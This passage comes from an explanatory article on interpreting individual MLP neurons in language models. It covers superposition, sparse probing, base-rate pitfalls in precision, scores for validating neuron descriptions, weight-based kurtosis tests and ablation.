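A threshold of 5 on the sum picks out only "social security". No threshold on neuron 1 alone can do this, because its activation is 2 on "social security" and 4 on "prime factors". The other two neurons have the same problem. The sum works because the three neurons fire together only on the target. It would fail if another phrase strongly activated two of them, for instance with activations of 3, 3 and 0.

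Sharing neurons in this way lets a layer represent far more phrases than it has neurons. Each layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons. Suppose every phrase activates exactly three of them, each at 1, and no two phrases share more than one neuron. The layer can then represent about 11 million phrases, with each neuron firing for up to 4,095 of them. When a phrase is present, the activations of its three neurons sum to 3, while those of any other phrase's neurons sum to at most 1. Real activations are noisier, so a real layer could not use this scheme as efficiently.

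The calculation also assumes that only one phrase is present at a time. If three other phrases were present together, and each shared a different neuron with "social security", the sum for "social security" would be 3 even though "social security" was absent. Word pairs avoid this problem because each token completes exactly one pair. Gurnee and colleagues therefore consider word pairs unusually well suited to superposition.

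Other rare features can occur together, but they seldom do. If two independent features each occur on one token in a thousand, both occur on only one in a million. Interference from one feature alone is much more common, but a nonlinear function can remove it fairly easily by setting weak activations to zero.

"Is French text" is less suitable for superposition than a word pair. A word pair is either present or absent, and a neuron can detect it from two pieces of information, so positive and negative examples are clearly separated. A model has to infer French from many small clues, and its internal value may be more like a probability. A weak signal for French would then be hard to distinguish from interference. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expected features of a whole passage, such as its language, to have their own neurons, and they found single neurons that predicted these features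 well.

### A union of narrower features

A probe for "is an athlete" can show the same rise in score without any superposition. The athlete neurons mentioned earlier each responded to one of five sports. Suppose each sport accounts for a fifth of the athletes and has a neuron that fires for all of its athletes and nobody else. A probe using one of these neurons has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2, for an F1 of 0.33. Using three raises the F1 to 0.75, and using all five raises it to 1.

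To tell a union from superposition, one can count how many of the neurons fire on each positive example. Only one of the sport neurons fires for each athlete, whereas all three phrase neurons fire on "social security". Precision and recall at k = 1 also help. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron detects something narrower than the label. All the neurons for two-word phrases had higher recall than precision.

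As with dense probes, a probe's success on a few neurons doesn't show that the model itself combines them. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, gives the example of a layer with one neuron for red circles, another for red squares and so on. A linear probe can detect red by adding up these neurons, but Olah argues that the layer has no feature for red.

The labels for the narrower features can also be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each athlete neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary and found that most of the neurons responded to words about their sport in general, including the names of athletes. The ice hockey neuron appeared to be a neuron for Canada.

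### A conjunction of independent features

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model might represent a feature that combines several properties, such as "is a living female soccer player", with three neurons, one for living people, one for women and one for soccer. Each neuron alone would be a poor detector because it would also fire for many other people. A probe on all three could detect the feature by requiring the sum of their activations to be high, as a probe does for "social security". The example is hypothetical, but they did find individual neurons that tracked a person's gender and whether the person was alive.

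Counting active neurons doesn't distinguish a conjunction from superposition, because in both cases all three neurons fire on every positive example. Looking at what else activates each neuron helps to tell them apart.

| Explanation | Neurons active on a positive example | What else activates one of the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | All | Unrelated inputs |
| Union | Usually one | Little, or inputs related to its narrower feature |
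| Conjunction | All | Inputs with one of the required properties, such as other women |

One can also probe for each suspected part separately. If the feature is a conjunction, the probes for "is female" and "plays soccer" should each score high at k = 1. But more than one explanation can be true at once, for example if the neuron for women is itself polysemantic.

A layer can combine the two strategies only to a limited extent. In a simplified version of Olah's argument, four neurons that are each on or off have 16 possible patterns. The neurons could represent four properties that occur in any combination, or 16 objects that occur one at a time. If the four properties occur in every combination, they use all 16 patterns and leave none for other features. If only one or two properties are usually present at once, many patterns go unused, which makes superposition possible.

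### Is it really superposition?

Polysemantic neurons alone don't demonstrate superposition, even for "social security", because the feature directions could just be rotated away from the neuron axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the directions, which must overlap while still allowing a decoder to recover each feature. A single sum of three neurons gives only one direction, so it can't meet this definition.

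Gurnee and colleagues support their interpretation with two claims, the first being that the model has more features than neurons. They argue that text contains an enormous number of rare phrases, names and facts, and that GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons (about 5 million). The claim is plausible, but they infer it from what models can do rather than from a count of features.

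Their second claim is that the neuron axes are meaningful, so a feature would tend to have its own neuron if there were enough neurons. Their evidence is the test described earlier, in which single neurons in Pythia 1B predicted two-word phrases better than randomly mixed axes did. The result held for layers 1 to 4, with the random scores averaged over five sets of axes. Usually, one to five neurons scored clearly above the rest.

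This is good evidence for treating neurons as meaningful axes, and the true difference may be larger than the one measured in the test. The probes only had to distinguish each phrase from others that shared a word with it, and clues from the surrounding text probably helped the random axes. But the comparison doesn't show that there are more features than neurons.

A model's weights provide some evidence of where superposition is most common. In the earlier example of arrows spaced around a circle, representing five features in two dimensions required arrows of length 1.20 and an offset of −0.447, while ten features require a length of 2.29 and an offset of −4.24. Representing more features thus requires larger input weights and more negative offsets. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of the input vector by the offset for each neuron in all seven Pythia models, and found this pattern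 mainly in the early layers. They conclude that the first quarter of the layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

The weights are weaker evidence than the phrase neurons. The circle example has a separate neuron for each feature, so it describes features packed into the residual stream rather than into the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and add that something other than superposition could explain the weights.

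*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate the effective number of features in each part of Pythia 70M. The number grew in the early layers, reaching about 5,600 for the MLP in layer 1, which has 2,048 neurons. It then fell through the middle layers and rose again before a final drop. The early peak fits the evidence from the weights, but the later rise means superposition may not simply decline with depth. These estimates depend on how well the autoencoder's units correspond to the model's own features.

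In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters, whose neurons have an activation of exactly zero when they don't fire. They looked for token detectors, neurons that fire at least 95% of the time on each of a few tokens and get at least 95% of their activations from those tokens. The largest model had 5,351, most of which detected variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". In some of its early layers, more than 70% of the neurons didn't fire on any of over 20 million tokens. Such a layer doesn't appear to be short of neurons, unless the inactive ones respond to very rare patterns.

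The two studies don't directly contradict each other. A single layer of that model has more than 35,000 neurons, so token detectors are a small minority. There are also far fewer single tokens than word pairs, so giving each one a neuron is easier. But Voita and colleagues found that larger models also had more neurons specialised for sequences of two and three tokens. Early layers evidently contain both dedicated and shared neurons, so a neuron's depth alone is weak evidence of which kind it is.

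### Features without a small set of neurons

Probes for false statements kept improving as neurons were added, up to about 1,024. That number may partly reflect the method, because if Gurnee and colleagues used their usual shortlist of 1,024 neurons per layer, they could not have tested larger probes. Either way, naming three or even thirty neurons would not locate this feature.

Later work did find neurons for a related property. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, report neurons that encode truthfulness across different subjects, in models of several sizes. They identified the neurons using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that often attract false answers. Suppressing these neurons lowered the models' scores on TruthfulQA and other benchmarks.

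This is consistent with the earlier result, because suppressing a group of neurons can change a model's answers even if no small subset of them is enough to detect a false statement. The drop on other benchmarks could also mean that the neurons help the model answer questions in general.

Prefixes and suffixes also had no small set of neurons representing them, probably for a different reason. Whether a token contains a given prefix never depends on the surrounding text, so the vector from the initial lookup already contains this information. Gurnee and colleagues think a model is unlikely to dedicate neurons to computing it again.

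### How model size changes the answer

A feature may need several neurons in one model and only one in another. Gurnee and colleagues compared the best single neuron for each feature across the Pythia models. Only the larger models had a neuron that detected facts about people or some features of whole passages well. Some other features became less concentrated as models grew, many changed little, and some varied without a clear pattern.

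They suggest two causes. The first is the quantization model of scaling, in which models learn features in order of how much each one improves their predictions. Parts of speech are useful enough for even a small model to learn, while larger models add rarer features. The second is neuron splitting. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, where a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalized for emphasis online. A probe for capitals would then do worse at k = 1 in the larger model and improve as k grew, because it could combine these neurons. A lower score at k = 1 therefore doesn't mean that the larger model represents capitals less well.

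These results date from 2023, and the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested language models with up to about 30 billion. Instead of starting from labelled features, they ran independently trained models on the same 10 million tokens and looked for matching neurons. Two neurons matched if each was the other's closest counterpart, judged by the correlation of their activations. The number of matches followed

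matches = c · N^α

where N is the number of neurons in the model, c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons thus has only three to five times as many matches. Between two training runs of Pythia 70M, for example, 1,535 of the 12,288 neurons matched, or 12%. For Pythia 410M, it was 5,178 of 98,304, or 5%.

The matched neurons became more selective in larger models, while the rest stayed unselective. The evidence is indirect, because Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity in language models mainly by whether a neuron's output vector favoured a small set of tokens. They also tested one matched neuron, L16.N11168 in Pythia 6.9B, directly on functions in six programming languages, and it picked out the JavaScript ones with an F1 of 0.98. The test didn't include ordinary prose, but the result fits the earlier finding that programming languages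 become easier to read from a few neurons as models grow.

Randomly chosen neurons show the opposite trend. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) sampled 1,000 neurons from models of different sizes, tested them on Gurnee and colleagues' features for human languages, programming languages and data sources, and found that they were less monosemantic in larger models. Both trends can hold because most neurons in a random sample match none of these features. A larger model may therefore have more neurons dedicated to a single feature, but they make up a smaller share of the total.

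Dravid and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which features compete for clean neurons. They rank features by importance, and give the feature at rank r an importance proportional to r^−β, with β above 1. The quantity s_r measures how much of the variation in that feature's best neuron comes from the feature, relative to everything else. The network then chooses the values of s_r that

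maximise Σ r^−β · log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm makes it less and less worthwhile to purify a neuron that is already fairly clean, so some of the budget goes to less important features. In the solution, the number of features with a clean neuron grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than the number of neurons, and the most important features get cleaner neurons as N increases. The measured values of α correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. But the model assumes from the start that there are more features than neurons, so its agreement with the data isn't independent evidence of superposition.

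## Testing whether a neuron fires only for its feature

When a probe that uses one neuron scores close to 1, the score is reasonable evidence that the neuron fires whenever the feature is present. If the feature is French text, for example, a few thousand passages can cover most of what French text looks like. The score is much weaker evidence that the neuron fires only when the feature is present, because the neuron may also respond to kinds of text that the negative examples leave out, or include in numbers too small to affect the score.

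### Two neurons with misleading scores

L1.N111 in Pythia 70M is one of the neurons that scored almost perfectly on Gurnee and colleagues' dataset of two-word phrases. But in 300 million tokens of more varied text, it fired on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". The score was correct for the dataset, which had no text that could have revealed these other triggers.

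Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. Its activations on paper titles and on other tokens looked clearly different when plotted as two separate distributions. But when Gurnee and colleagues counted the firings, less than half were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which make up such a small share of the text outside paper titles that they barely affected the F1 score.

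### Base rates

The title neuron is an example of a general problem with rare features. Let π be the share of tokens that have the feature, r the neuron's recall, and f its false-firing rate, which is the share of tokens without the feature on which it fires anyway. Then

precision = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π))

Suppose the feature is present on 0.1% of tokens, and the neuron has a recall of 95% and a false-firing rate of 0.1%. On a balanced dataset with 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the neuron would fire correctly about 950 times and falsely about once, for a precision of 99.9%. On a million tokens of natural text, with 1,000 positives and 999,000 negatives, it would fire correctly about 950 times and falsely about 999 times, for a precision of about 49%. Its F1 falls from 0.97 to 0.64 only because the feature is rarer in natural text than in the balanced dataset.

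The table shows how precision changes with the false-firing rate when the other two numbers stay fixed.

| False-firing rate | Precision on balanced data | Precision on natural text | False firings expected in 1,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 8.7% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 48.7% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 90.5% | 0.1 |
| 0.001% | 99.999% | 99.0% | 0.01 |

The formula converts precision on balanced data to precision on natural text if f is known. But 1,000 negatives are far too few to measure f. A neuron could easily have no false firings on them whether its precision on natural text is 49% or 99%.

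The formula also assumes that the negatives are a random sample of all text without the feature. For L1.N111, the negatives were a narrow selection, so even an exact measurement of f on them would have been weak evidence about f on other text.

Mislabelled tokens also limit how accurately the false-firing rate can be measured. Suppose 0.1% of the tokens labelled "not French" are French, perhaps because an English article quotes a French sentence. A perfect French neuron would fire on them and appear to have a false-firing rate of 0.1%. Someone therefore has to read the text where the apparent false firings occur before counting them as errors.

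### Triggers too rare to find by sampling

A larger random sample helps, but it can't rule out rare triggers. If the false-firing rate is f, the chance of seeing no false firing in n independent tokens is

(1 − f)^n ≈ e^(−f·n)

This chance is 5% when f is about 3/n. So if a neuron never fires on 3 million random tokens that lack the feature, its false-firing rate could still be as high as one per million, at 95% confidence. In 10 billion such tokens, that would be 10,000 false firings. The limit is higher if the tokens come from only a few documents, because tokens from the same document aren't independent.

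The effect of 10,000 false firings on precision depends on how common the feature is. If French makes up 0.1% of those 10 billion tokens and the neuron has a recall of 95%, it fires correctly 9.5 million times, so its precision is still 99.9%. For a feature that occurs once per million tokens, the neuron would fire correctly only 9,500 times, and its precision would be 49%. Random sampling can therefore show that a neuron for a common feature has high precision, but it can't show that the neuron has only one meaning.

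Gurnee and colleagues suggest that even important, common features may share their neurons with rare ones, since superposition suits features that never occur together. This is also a reason to expect hidden triggers. They consider their neurons for French and for programming languages monosemantic, but say that this is extremely hard to prove. In 2023, they knew of no study that had rigorously demonstrated monosemantic neurons in a transformer language model, though they found the evidence from image classifiers convincing.

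### The illusion of the strongest examples

The quickest way to interpret a neuron is to read the texts on which it fires most strongly, but this can mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. The sentences that most activated its unit 221 shared a clear pattern within each dataset, but the pattern changed from one dataset to another. A researcher with only one of the datasets would have given the unit a simple and wrong description. On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns.

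"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to the data, because common text datasets cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. The geometry of BERT's internal representations also contributes, because sentences with similar representations tend to resemble each other. The examples that activate a unit most strongly can therefore share a pattern that has little to do with the unit's overall behavior.

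The units in this study were coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, so the findings aren't direct evidence about MLP neurons. But random directions also had top examples that looked coherent, so coherent top examples are poor evidence that a unit of any kind, including an MLP neuron, has a single meaning.

An MLP neuron can mislead in the same way, as L1.N111 did. Gurnee and colleagues looked at its top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens of training text, and 16 were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who read only that list would probably have concluded that the neuron was for a fragment of German. Searching more text had made the list less varied, because one very strong trigger filled most of it.

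### Better checks

A slightly more reliable check is to average the neuron's activation separately for each token in the vocabulary, so that one strong trigger can take up only one line of the list. Separating the averages by context as well makes them even more informative. In Pythia 1B, for example, neuron L6.N3108 fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use the same word, a difference that an average over all code would hide.

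Averages can also hide a neuron's activations in rare contexts. Suppose the token "he" occurs a million times, and a neuron has an activation of 5 on the 100 occurrences that follow "Schön" and 0 on all others. Its average activation for "he" is 0.0005, which is too small to notice.

The researcher should therefore also sample texts from the whole range of activations. One way is to divide the range into bands, read a random sample from each, and combine the results:

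precision = Σ n_b·p_b / Σ n_b

where n_b is the number of firings in band b and p_b is the share of the sampled ones that have the feature. Suppose a neuron fires strongly 1,000 times, always on French, and weakly 9,000 times, 60% of them on French. All of its top 1,000 examples are French, but its precision is 64%. Raising the threshold to exclude weak firings would raise precision to 100%, at the cost of recall. A figure for precision therefore means little without the threshold.

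Descriptions based on top examples do seem to fit weaker activations poorly. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) compared these with descriptions derived from a neuron's weights. For 150 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model judged which description better explained why the neuron fired on a given text. Against the strongest method based on top examples, the weight-based descriptions had their largest advantage on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where they won 63% to 69% of comparisons. Those texts are still far from the weakest that make a neuron fire.

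For a gated neuron, the range includes negative activations. L18.N9005 in Gemma 2 2B reaches 2.76 on code that compares positive and negative quantities, and −4.53 on a sentence saying that something "wasn't until 1817". Looking only at its highest activations would reveal only half of what it does.

It is easy to add a count of the neuron's firings to both checks, and such a count revealed the problem with the title neuron. Researchers should take the counts from natural text or reweight them to match it.

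The last check is to look for firings in text where the feature should be absent. For a French neuron, one could remove everything that language-identification software marks as French, divide the rest into subsets such as German novels, Chinese news, chemistry papers and Python code, and read the examples in each subset that activate the neuron most strongly. Gurnee and colleagues consider this manual search necessary because random samples and averages will probably miss a rare enough feature.

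This search works better than reading the top examples overall because French text no longer fills the list. It can also need far less text than random sampling. If a trigger occurs once per million tokens in general but once per thousand in German philosophy, 3,000 tokens of German philosophy would give a 95% chance of finding it, while a random sample would need 3 million. It is hard to know which subset to search, however. It makes sense to include both text similar to French, such as Catalan or English menus with French dishes, and text with no obvious connection to it.

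### What counts as French?

These searches will nearly always find exceptions, which then need to be interpreted. For example, the French neuron also fires on French names and on what Gurnee and colleagues describe as other tokens strongly associated with France. This refutes the claim that it fires only on French text, but the neuron could still be monosemantic, because "French text" may have been the wrong name for its one feature.

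An exception refines a label if one new description covers both the old triggers and the exception, and correctly predicts what the neuron does on new text. For the French neuron, the new label might be "words associated with France or the French language". This label predicts that the neuron will fire on "Marseille" in an English travel guide and on untested French surnames, and it is wrong too if those predictions fail.

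An exception refutes the idea that a neuron has a single meaning if only a list can describe everything the neuron fires on. "Prime factors, International Coven and German words beginning with Schönhe" would fit some of the firings of L1.N111, but it doesn't help predict the next phrase that will make the neuron fire. A label can also become so broad that no firing would count against it. "Anything to do with France" could cover firings on wine, cycling and revolutions, so the researcher should write down what a new label excludes before testing it.

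Applied to the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues describe, the distinction gives the following results.

| First label | What the neuron does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| French text | Also fires on French names in other languages | Refined, if the broader label predicts new cases |
| Title of a paper | Also fires on section titles | Refined to titles of papers and sections |
| Code in a programming language | Many such neurons don't fire in comments | Refined to a narrower label |
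| Passive verb (L8.N8915 in Pythia 6.9B) | Also fires on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles | Unclear |
| One two-word phrase (L1.N111 in Pythia 70M) | Also fires on many unrelated phrases | Refuted |

Unlike the other neurons, the code neurons sometimes fail to fire on their feature, which lowers recall rather than precision. These misses are still evidence about the label, because a neuron that does not fire on comments probably responds to the syntax of the code rather than to the file being a program.

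The passive-verb neuron is the hardest to classify. Its triggers are grammatically related, but no ordinary term covers exactly that set. The model may have learned a useful category that people have no name for. But a person could invent a category to fit almost any set of firings, so the new label again has to be tested on fresh examples. What counts as an error also depends on the researcher's purpose. Someone who needs a detector for French text should count French names in English articles as errors, even if they fit the neuron's feature.

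### Testing written descriptions at scale

Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of neurons this way by hand, so researchers have language models write the descriptions. In 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its description, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

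Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all neurons. They built two sets of sentences for each neuron:

- To test "if", they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each one in a sentence.
- To test "only if", they searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each passage fitted the description.

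They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous. A neuron counted as firing if its activation was above zero.

Huang and colleagues report average scores of 0.64 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.56 for F1. They treat the description as a prediction of whether the neuron will fire. Sparse probing treats the neuron as the detector, which swaps precision and recall. The neuron's precision is then 0.50, so about half of its firings were on text that didn't fit the description. Its recall is 0.64, so it fired on about two-thirds of the sentences that did fit. F1 stays the same because it weights precision and recall equally.

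Some of the errors are hard to blame on vaguely worded descriptions. A neuron described as responding to colour words fired on "violet" but not on "magenta", and it also fired in a sentence about opening a bakery. One described as responding to days of the week did not fire on "Thursday". Another, described as responding to four-digit years, did not fire on "2003" but fired in a sentence about improving a website.

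The descriptions had some value, since random pairings of neurons and descriptions had an F1 of zero. But the original scores didn't help identify the reliable ones, because their correlation with F1 across these 300 neurons was −0.1. All the original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a strong correlation, but −0.1 is still a poor result for a quality score.

Part of the gap comes from how GPT-4's score was calculated. The score used ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in 10,000 does, the chance is about 0.05%, so the wrong description will almost certainly get a perfect score. The sample would also usually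 miss a rare, unrelated trigger that causes only moderate activations, because texts containing it wouldn't be in the top five and would seldom be picked at random.

Three aspects of the test limit what we can conclude from the F1 of 0.56. It counts any activation above zero as a firing, however weak, and a higher threshold might have raised precision. It also mixes invented sentences with ones from a corpus, so the precision of 0.50 isn't an estimate for natural text. Finally, even a perfectly monosemantic neuron would score badly if GPT-4's description of it were wrong.

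Explanations written in natural language can also be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues note that "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003, and that "the explanations often need their own explanations". They also tested whether the model uses the neurons in the way the explanations describe, and found little or no evidence that it does.

### Scores that can detect a wrong label

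To test whether a neuron fires only for its feature, a score must drop when the label is wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked this for 18 scores in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They start with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and an invented neuron that fires on pets, here the dogs and the cat. Like Huang and colleagues, they treat the label as the prediction. The table treats the neuron as the detector instead, so it swaps their precision and recall. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of inputs that have the label and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that have the label, make the neuron fire, or both.

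| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Recall alone can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", and precision alone can't distinguish it from "animal". IoU and F1 are both highest for the correct label. They always rank labels in the same order, because F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU).

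Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. Both start from a label that fits a neuron well:

- In the missing-labels test, they remove half of the positive labels at random. The neuron now fires on many inputs without the label, as a polysemantic neuron does if its label names only one of its meanings.
- In the extra-labels test, they add positive labels at random until there are twice as many. The neuron now fails to fire on many inputs with the label, as it would if the label were too broad.

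A score should fall in both tests. They rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and counted a fall only if it was larger than 0.001. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons. They used real units from vision and language models, as well as simulated neurons that matched their label perfectly. The table gives results on real units for some of the scores, again with the neuron as the detector.

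| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Recall alone | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 99.99% | No |
| Difference of means | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Correlation, on top and random examples | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
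| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

Cosine similarity is like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The version of AUPRC that passed uses the label to predict the neuron's firing. The version that uses the neuron's firing to predict the label was borderline because it failed for simulated neurons on perfectly balanced data.

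The missing-labels test is the one that matters for whether a neuron fires only for its feature. Difference of means and AUROC, two common scores in work on neurons, both failed it. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on two unrelated features, each present on 0.05% of tokens, and never on anything else. If the label covers only one of them, precision is 0.5, but AUROC is 0.99975 because the neuron is inactive on nearly all tokens without the label. Both scores can still help find candidate neurons, but they can't confirm that a candidate has only one meaning.

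The failures mostly come from rare features. In the simulations, every score except precision alone passed the extra-labels test for neurons that fired on more than 10% of inputs. Scores such as accuracy and AUROC became insensitive to the extra labels only when neurons fired rarely.

Even a score that passed needs suitable data. F1 is one of the five that passed, and the title neuron's F1 was above 0.95, but F1 can detect a label that is too narrow only if inputs outside the label appear in realistic numbers. Similarly, correlation passed on a uniform sample but failed when half of the sample came from the strongest activations, which is the kind of sample used to score the GPT-4 descriptions. Tests with positives written by a language model have a similar weakness, because the comparison set may include unlabelled texts that have the feature.

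Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose function they already knew, such as those in the output layer of an image classifier. Correlation was best at picking out the correct labels, followed by cosine similarity, AUPRC and then F1 and IoU. They advise some caution with cosine similarity, since adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations changes it. Correlation is also useful because it doesn't require a threshold.

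### Splitting a neuron into several meanings

A method that writes one description per neuron will do badly on a polysemantic neuron, however good the score. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, instead look for several descriptions:

1. Collect the texts on which the neuron fires most strongly and have GPT-4o propose explanations.
2. Split the explanations into single conditions, such as "fires on the symbol #".
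3. Group conditions with similar wording and keep one from each group.
4. Rewrite each of these up to five times, keeping the version that best predicts the neuron's activations.

They applied this to 200 neurons in each of four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron, depending on the layer. The correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, and rewriting accounted for 0.05 to 0.10 of that correlation. Even at the highest correlation, the descriptions account for less than half of the variation in activation.

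The number of meanings is also a doubtful measure of polysemanticity. For L5.N12085 in Llama, the method produced three: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), names of towns known for an institution or event, and names of any populated place. The second includes the first and the third includes the second, so they look more like three attempts to label one meaning than three separate meanings.

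The method can also lose a trigger. One of the first explanations for L5.N8893 was that it fires on words such as "calculate" and "compute". None of the six final descriptions mentions calculation; they are all about symbols, comments and faulty or unfinished code. The first explanation may have been wrong, but a search for exceptions should test such an explanation before dropping it.

*NeuronScope* starts with the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, drawn from two text collections, so it can't find a meaning that appears only at moderate activations or in other text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results may depend on the quality and diversity of these samples. They also chose the neurons that fired most often, which may not be typical. The method is more useful for suggesting what else to search for than for showing that a neuron has no other meanings.

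### Looking for signs in the weights

Every check so far depends on finding the right text. Weights don't have this limitation, since a trigger can leave a trace in them however rarely it occurs. Avrahamy and colleagues propose a sign of monosemanticity that requires no text at all. They multiply a neuron's output vector w by the matrix U that the model uses to score possible next tokens:

z = w·U

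The result has one number per token in the vocabulary, which measures how much the neuron directly raises or lowers that token's score. They then calculate the kurtosis of these numbers:

kurtosis = average of ((z_i − μ)/s)⁴ − 3

where μ is the mean of the numbers and s their standard deviation. Kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and high if a few tokens have extreme values. If a neuron raises 0.1% of the vocabulary by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, for example, its kurtosis is about 995.

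The test used neurons from Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B that earlier research had identified as promoting a single concept. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. In a separate OLMo model, kurtosis was close to zero before training and rose sharply early in training, so it reflects something the model learned.

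This difference between the groups is real, but kurtosis is a weak test for any one neuron, again because of base rates. Suppose 100 of 10,000 neurons each promote a single concept. A cutoff at the 90th percentile of kurtosis would select 1,000 neurons, including about 50 of the 100. Only about 5% of the selected neurons would promote a single concept, and the cutoff would miss about half of the neurons that do.

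Kurtosis of the output vector also measures which tokens a neuron promotes, but "only if" is about what makes it fire. A neuron could fire on several unrelated phrases and still promote one small group of tokens, while a neuron that fired only on French might promote a large part of the vocabulary. If the French neuron raised 10% of all tokens equally, its kurtosis would be only about 5. Badly trained tokens with extreme vectors can also produce high values, so Avrahamy and colleagues exclude known ones when they search for high-kurtosis directions.

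That search, called ROTATE, is more relevant to whether a neuron fires only for its feature, because it also works on the neuron's input vectors. It looks for a direction close to the original vector but with higher kurtosis, sets aside the tokens that stand out, and repeats this 50 times. Each direction it finds is a candidate for one of the neuron's meanings. The test of these candidates used 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 that shouldn't, all written by a language model. Between 46% and 71% of the candidates passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% of random ones.

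The method can find only meanings that line up with the model's vocabulary, and Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have other functions, such as tracking position in the text. It may also miss a trigger like "prime factors", since the vocabulary has no single token for the phrase. But it can suggest what text to test a neuron on. If one of the directions for a French neuron pointed to words about chess, the researcher could run the neuron on English chess commentary, which would be rare in a random sample of text.

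## Testing whether the model uses the neuron

The model may not use a neuron even if the neuron detects French accurately. This is Antverg and Belinkov's second criticism of research on individual neurons. They tested this by changing the top neurons in each ranking and checking how the model's word predictions changed. As in their probing tests, these "neurons" were entries of M-BERT's hidden state.

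They tried two kinds of change. Ablation set the chosen entries to zero. Translation (in the geometric sense) moved each entry from its average for one value of a property towards its average for another:

h_j → h_j + α_j·(q_j(z′) − q_j(z))

Here q_j(z) is the average of entry j over words whose property has the value z, such as feminine, and α_j is a step size that is larger for higher-ranked entries. They counted how often the model then predicted a different word, and how often that word differed from the original only in the property, as "made" differs from "makes" in tense.

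In most tests, setting about 400 of the 768 entries in layer 2 to zero did not raise the error rate. Zeroing the top 50 entries for Spanish gender in that layer produced errors on only 1% of words. Translating the same 50 entries produced errors on 49%, and on 37% of words the model predicted the right word with the wrong gender. Translation gives better evidence of whether the model uses these entries, because so many of the errors were specific to gender. But it moved the top-ranked entry by eight times the difference between the two averages, probably far outside its normal range.

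The Gaussian probe's ranking found the best small sets of entries for probing but did worst under translation. For English tense in layer 2, translating 150 entries chosen by this ranking changed the tense of 26% of words, while translating 30 entries chosen by the difference of means changed 38%. Part of this gap arises because translation moves each entry in proportion to the difference of means. The linear probe's ranking has no such direct advantage, but it also beat the Gaussian probe's ranking in most cases. A ranking that works well for probing can therefore be a poor guide to which entries the model uses.

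### Ablation

Ablating a neuron takes four steps:

1. Run the model on text that has the feature and record the loss L, which measures how badly it predicts each next token.
2. Run it again on the same text, replacing the neuron's activation at every token with a fixed value v.
3. Calculate the relative rise in loss, (L_ablated − L) / L.
4. Repeat this on text without the feature, where the loss should hardly change.

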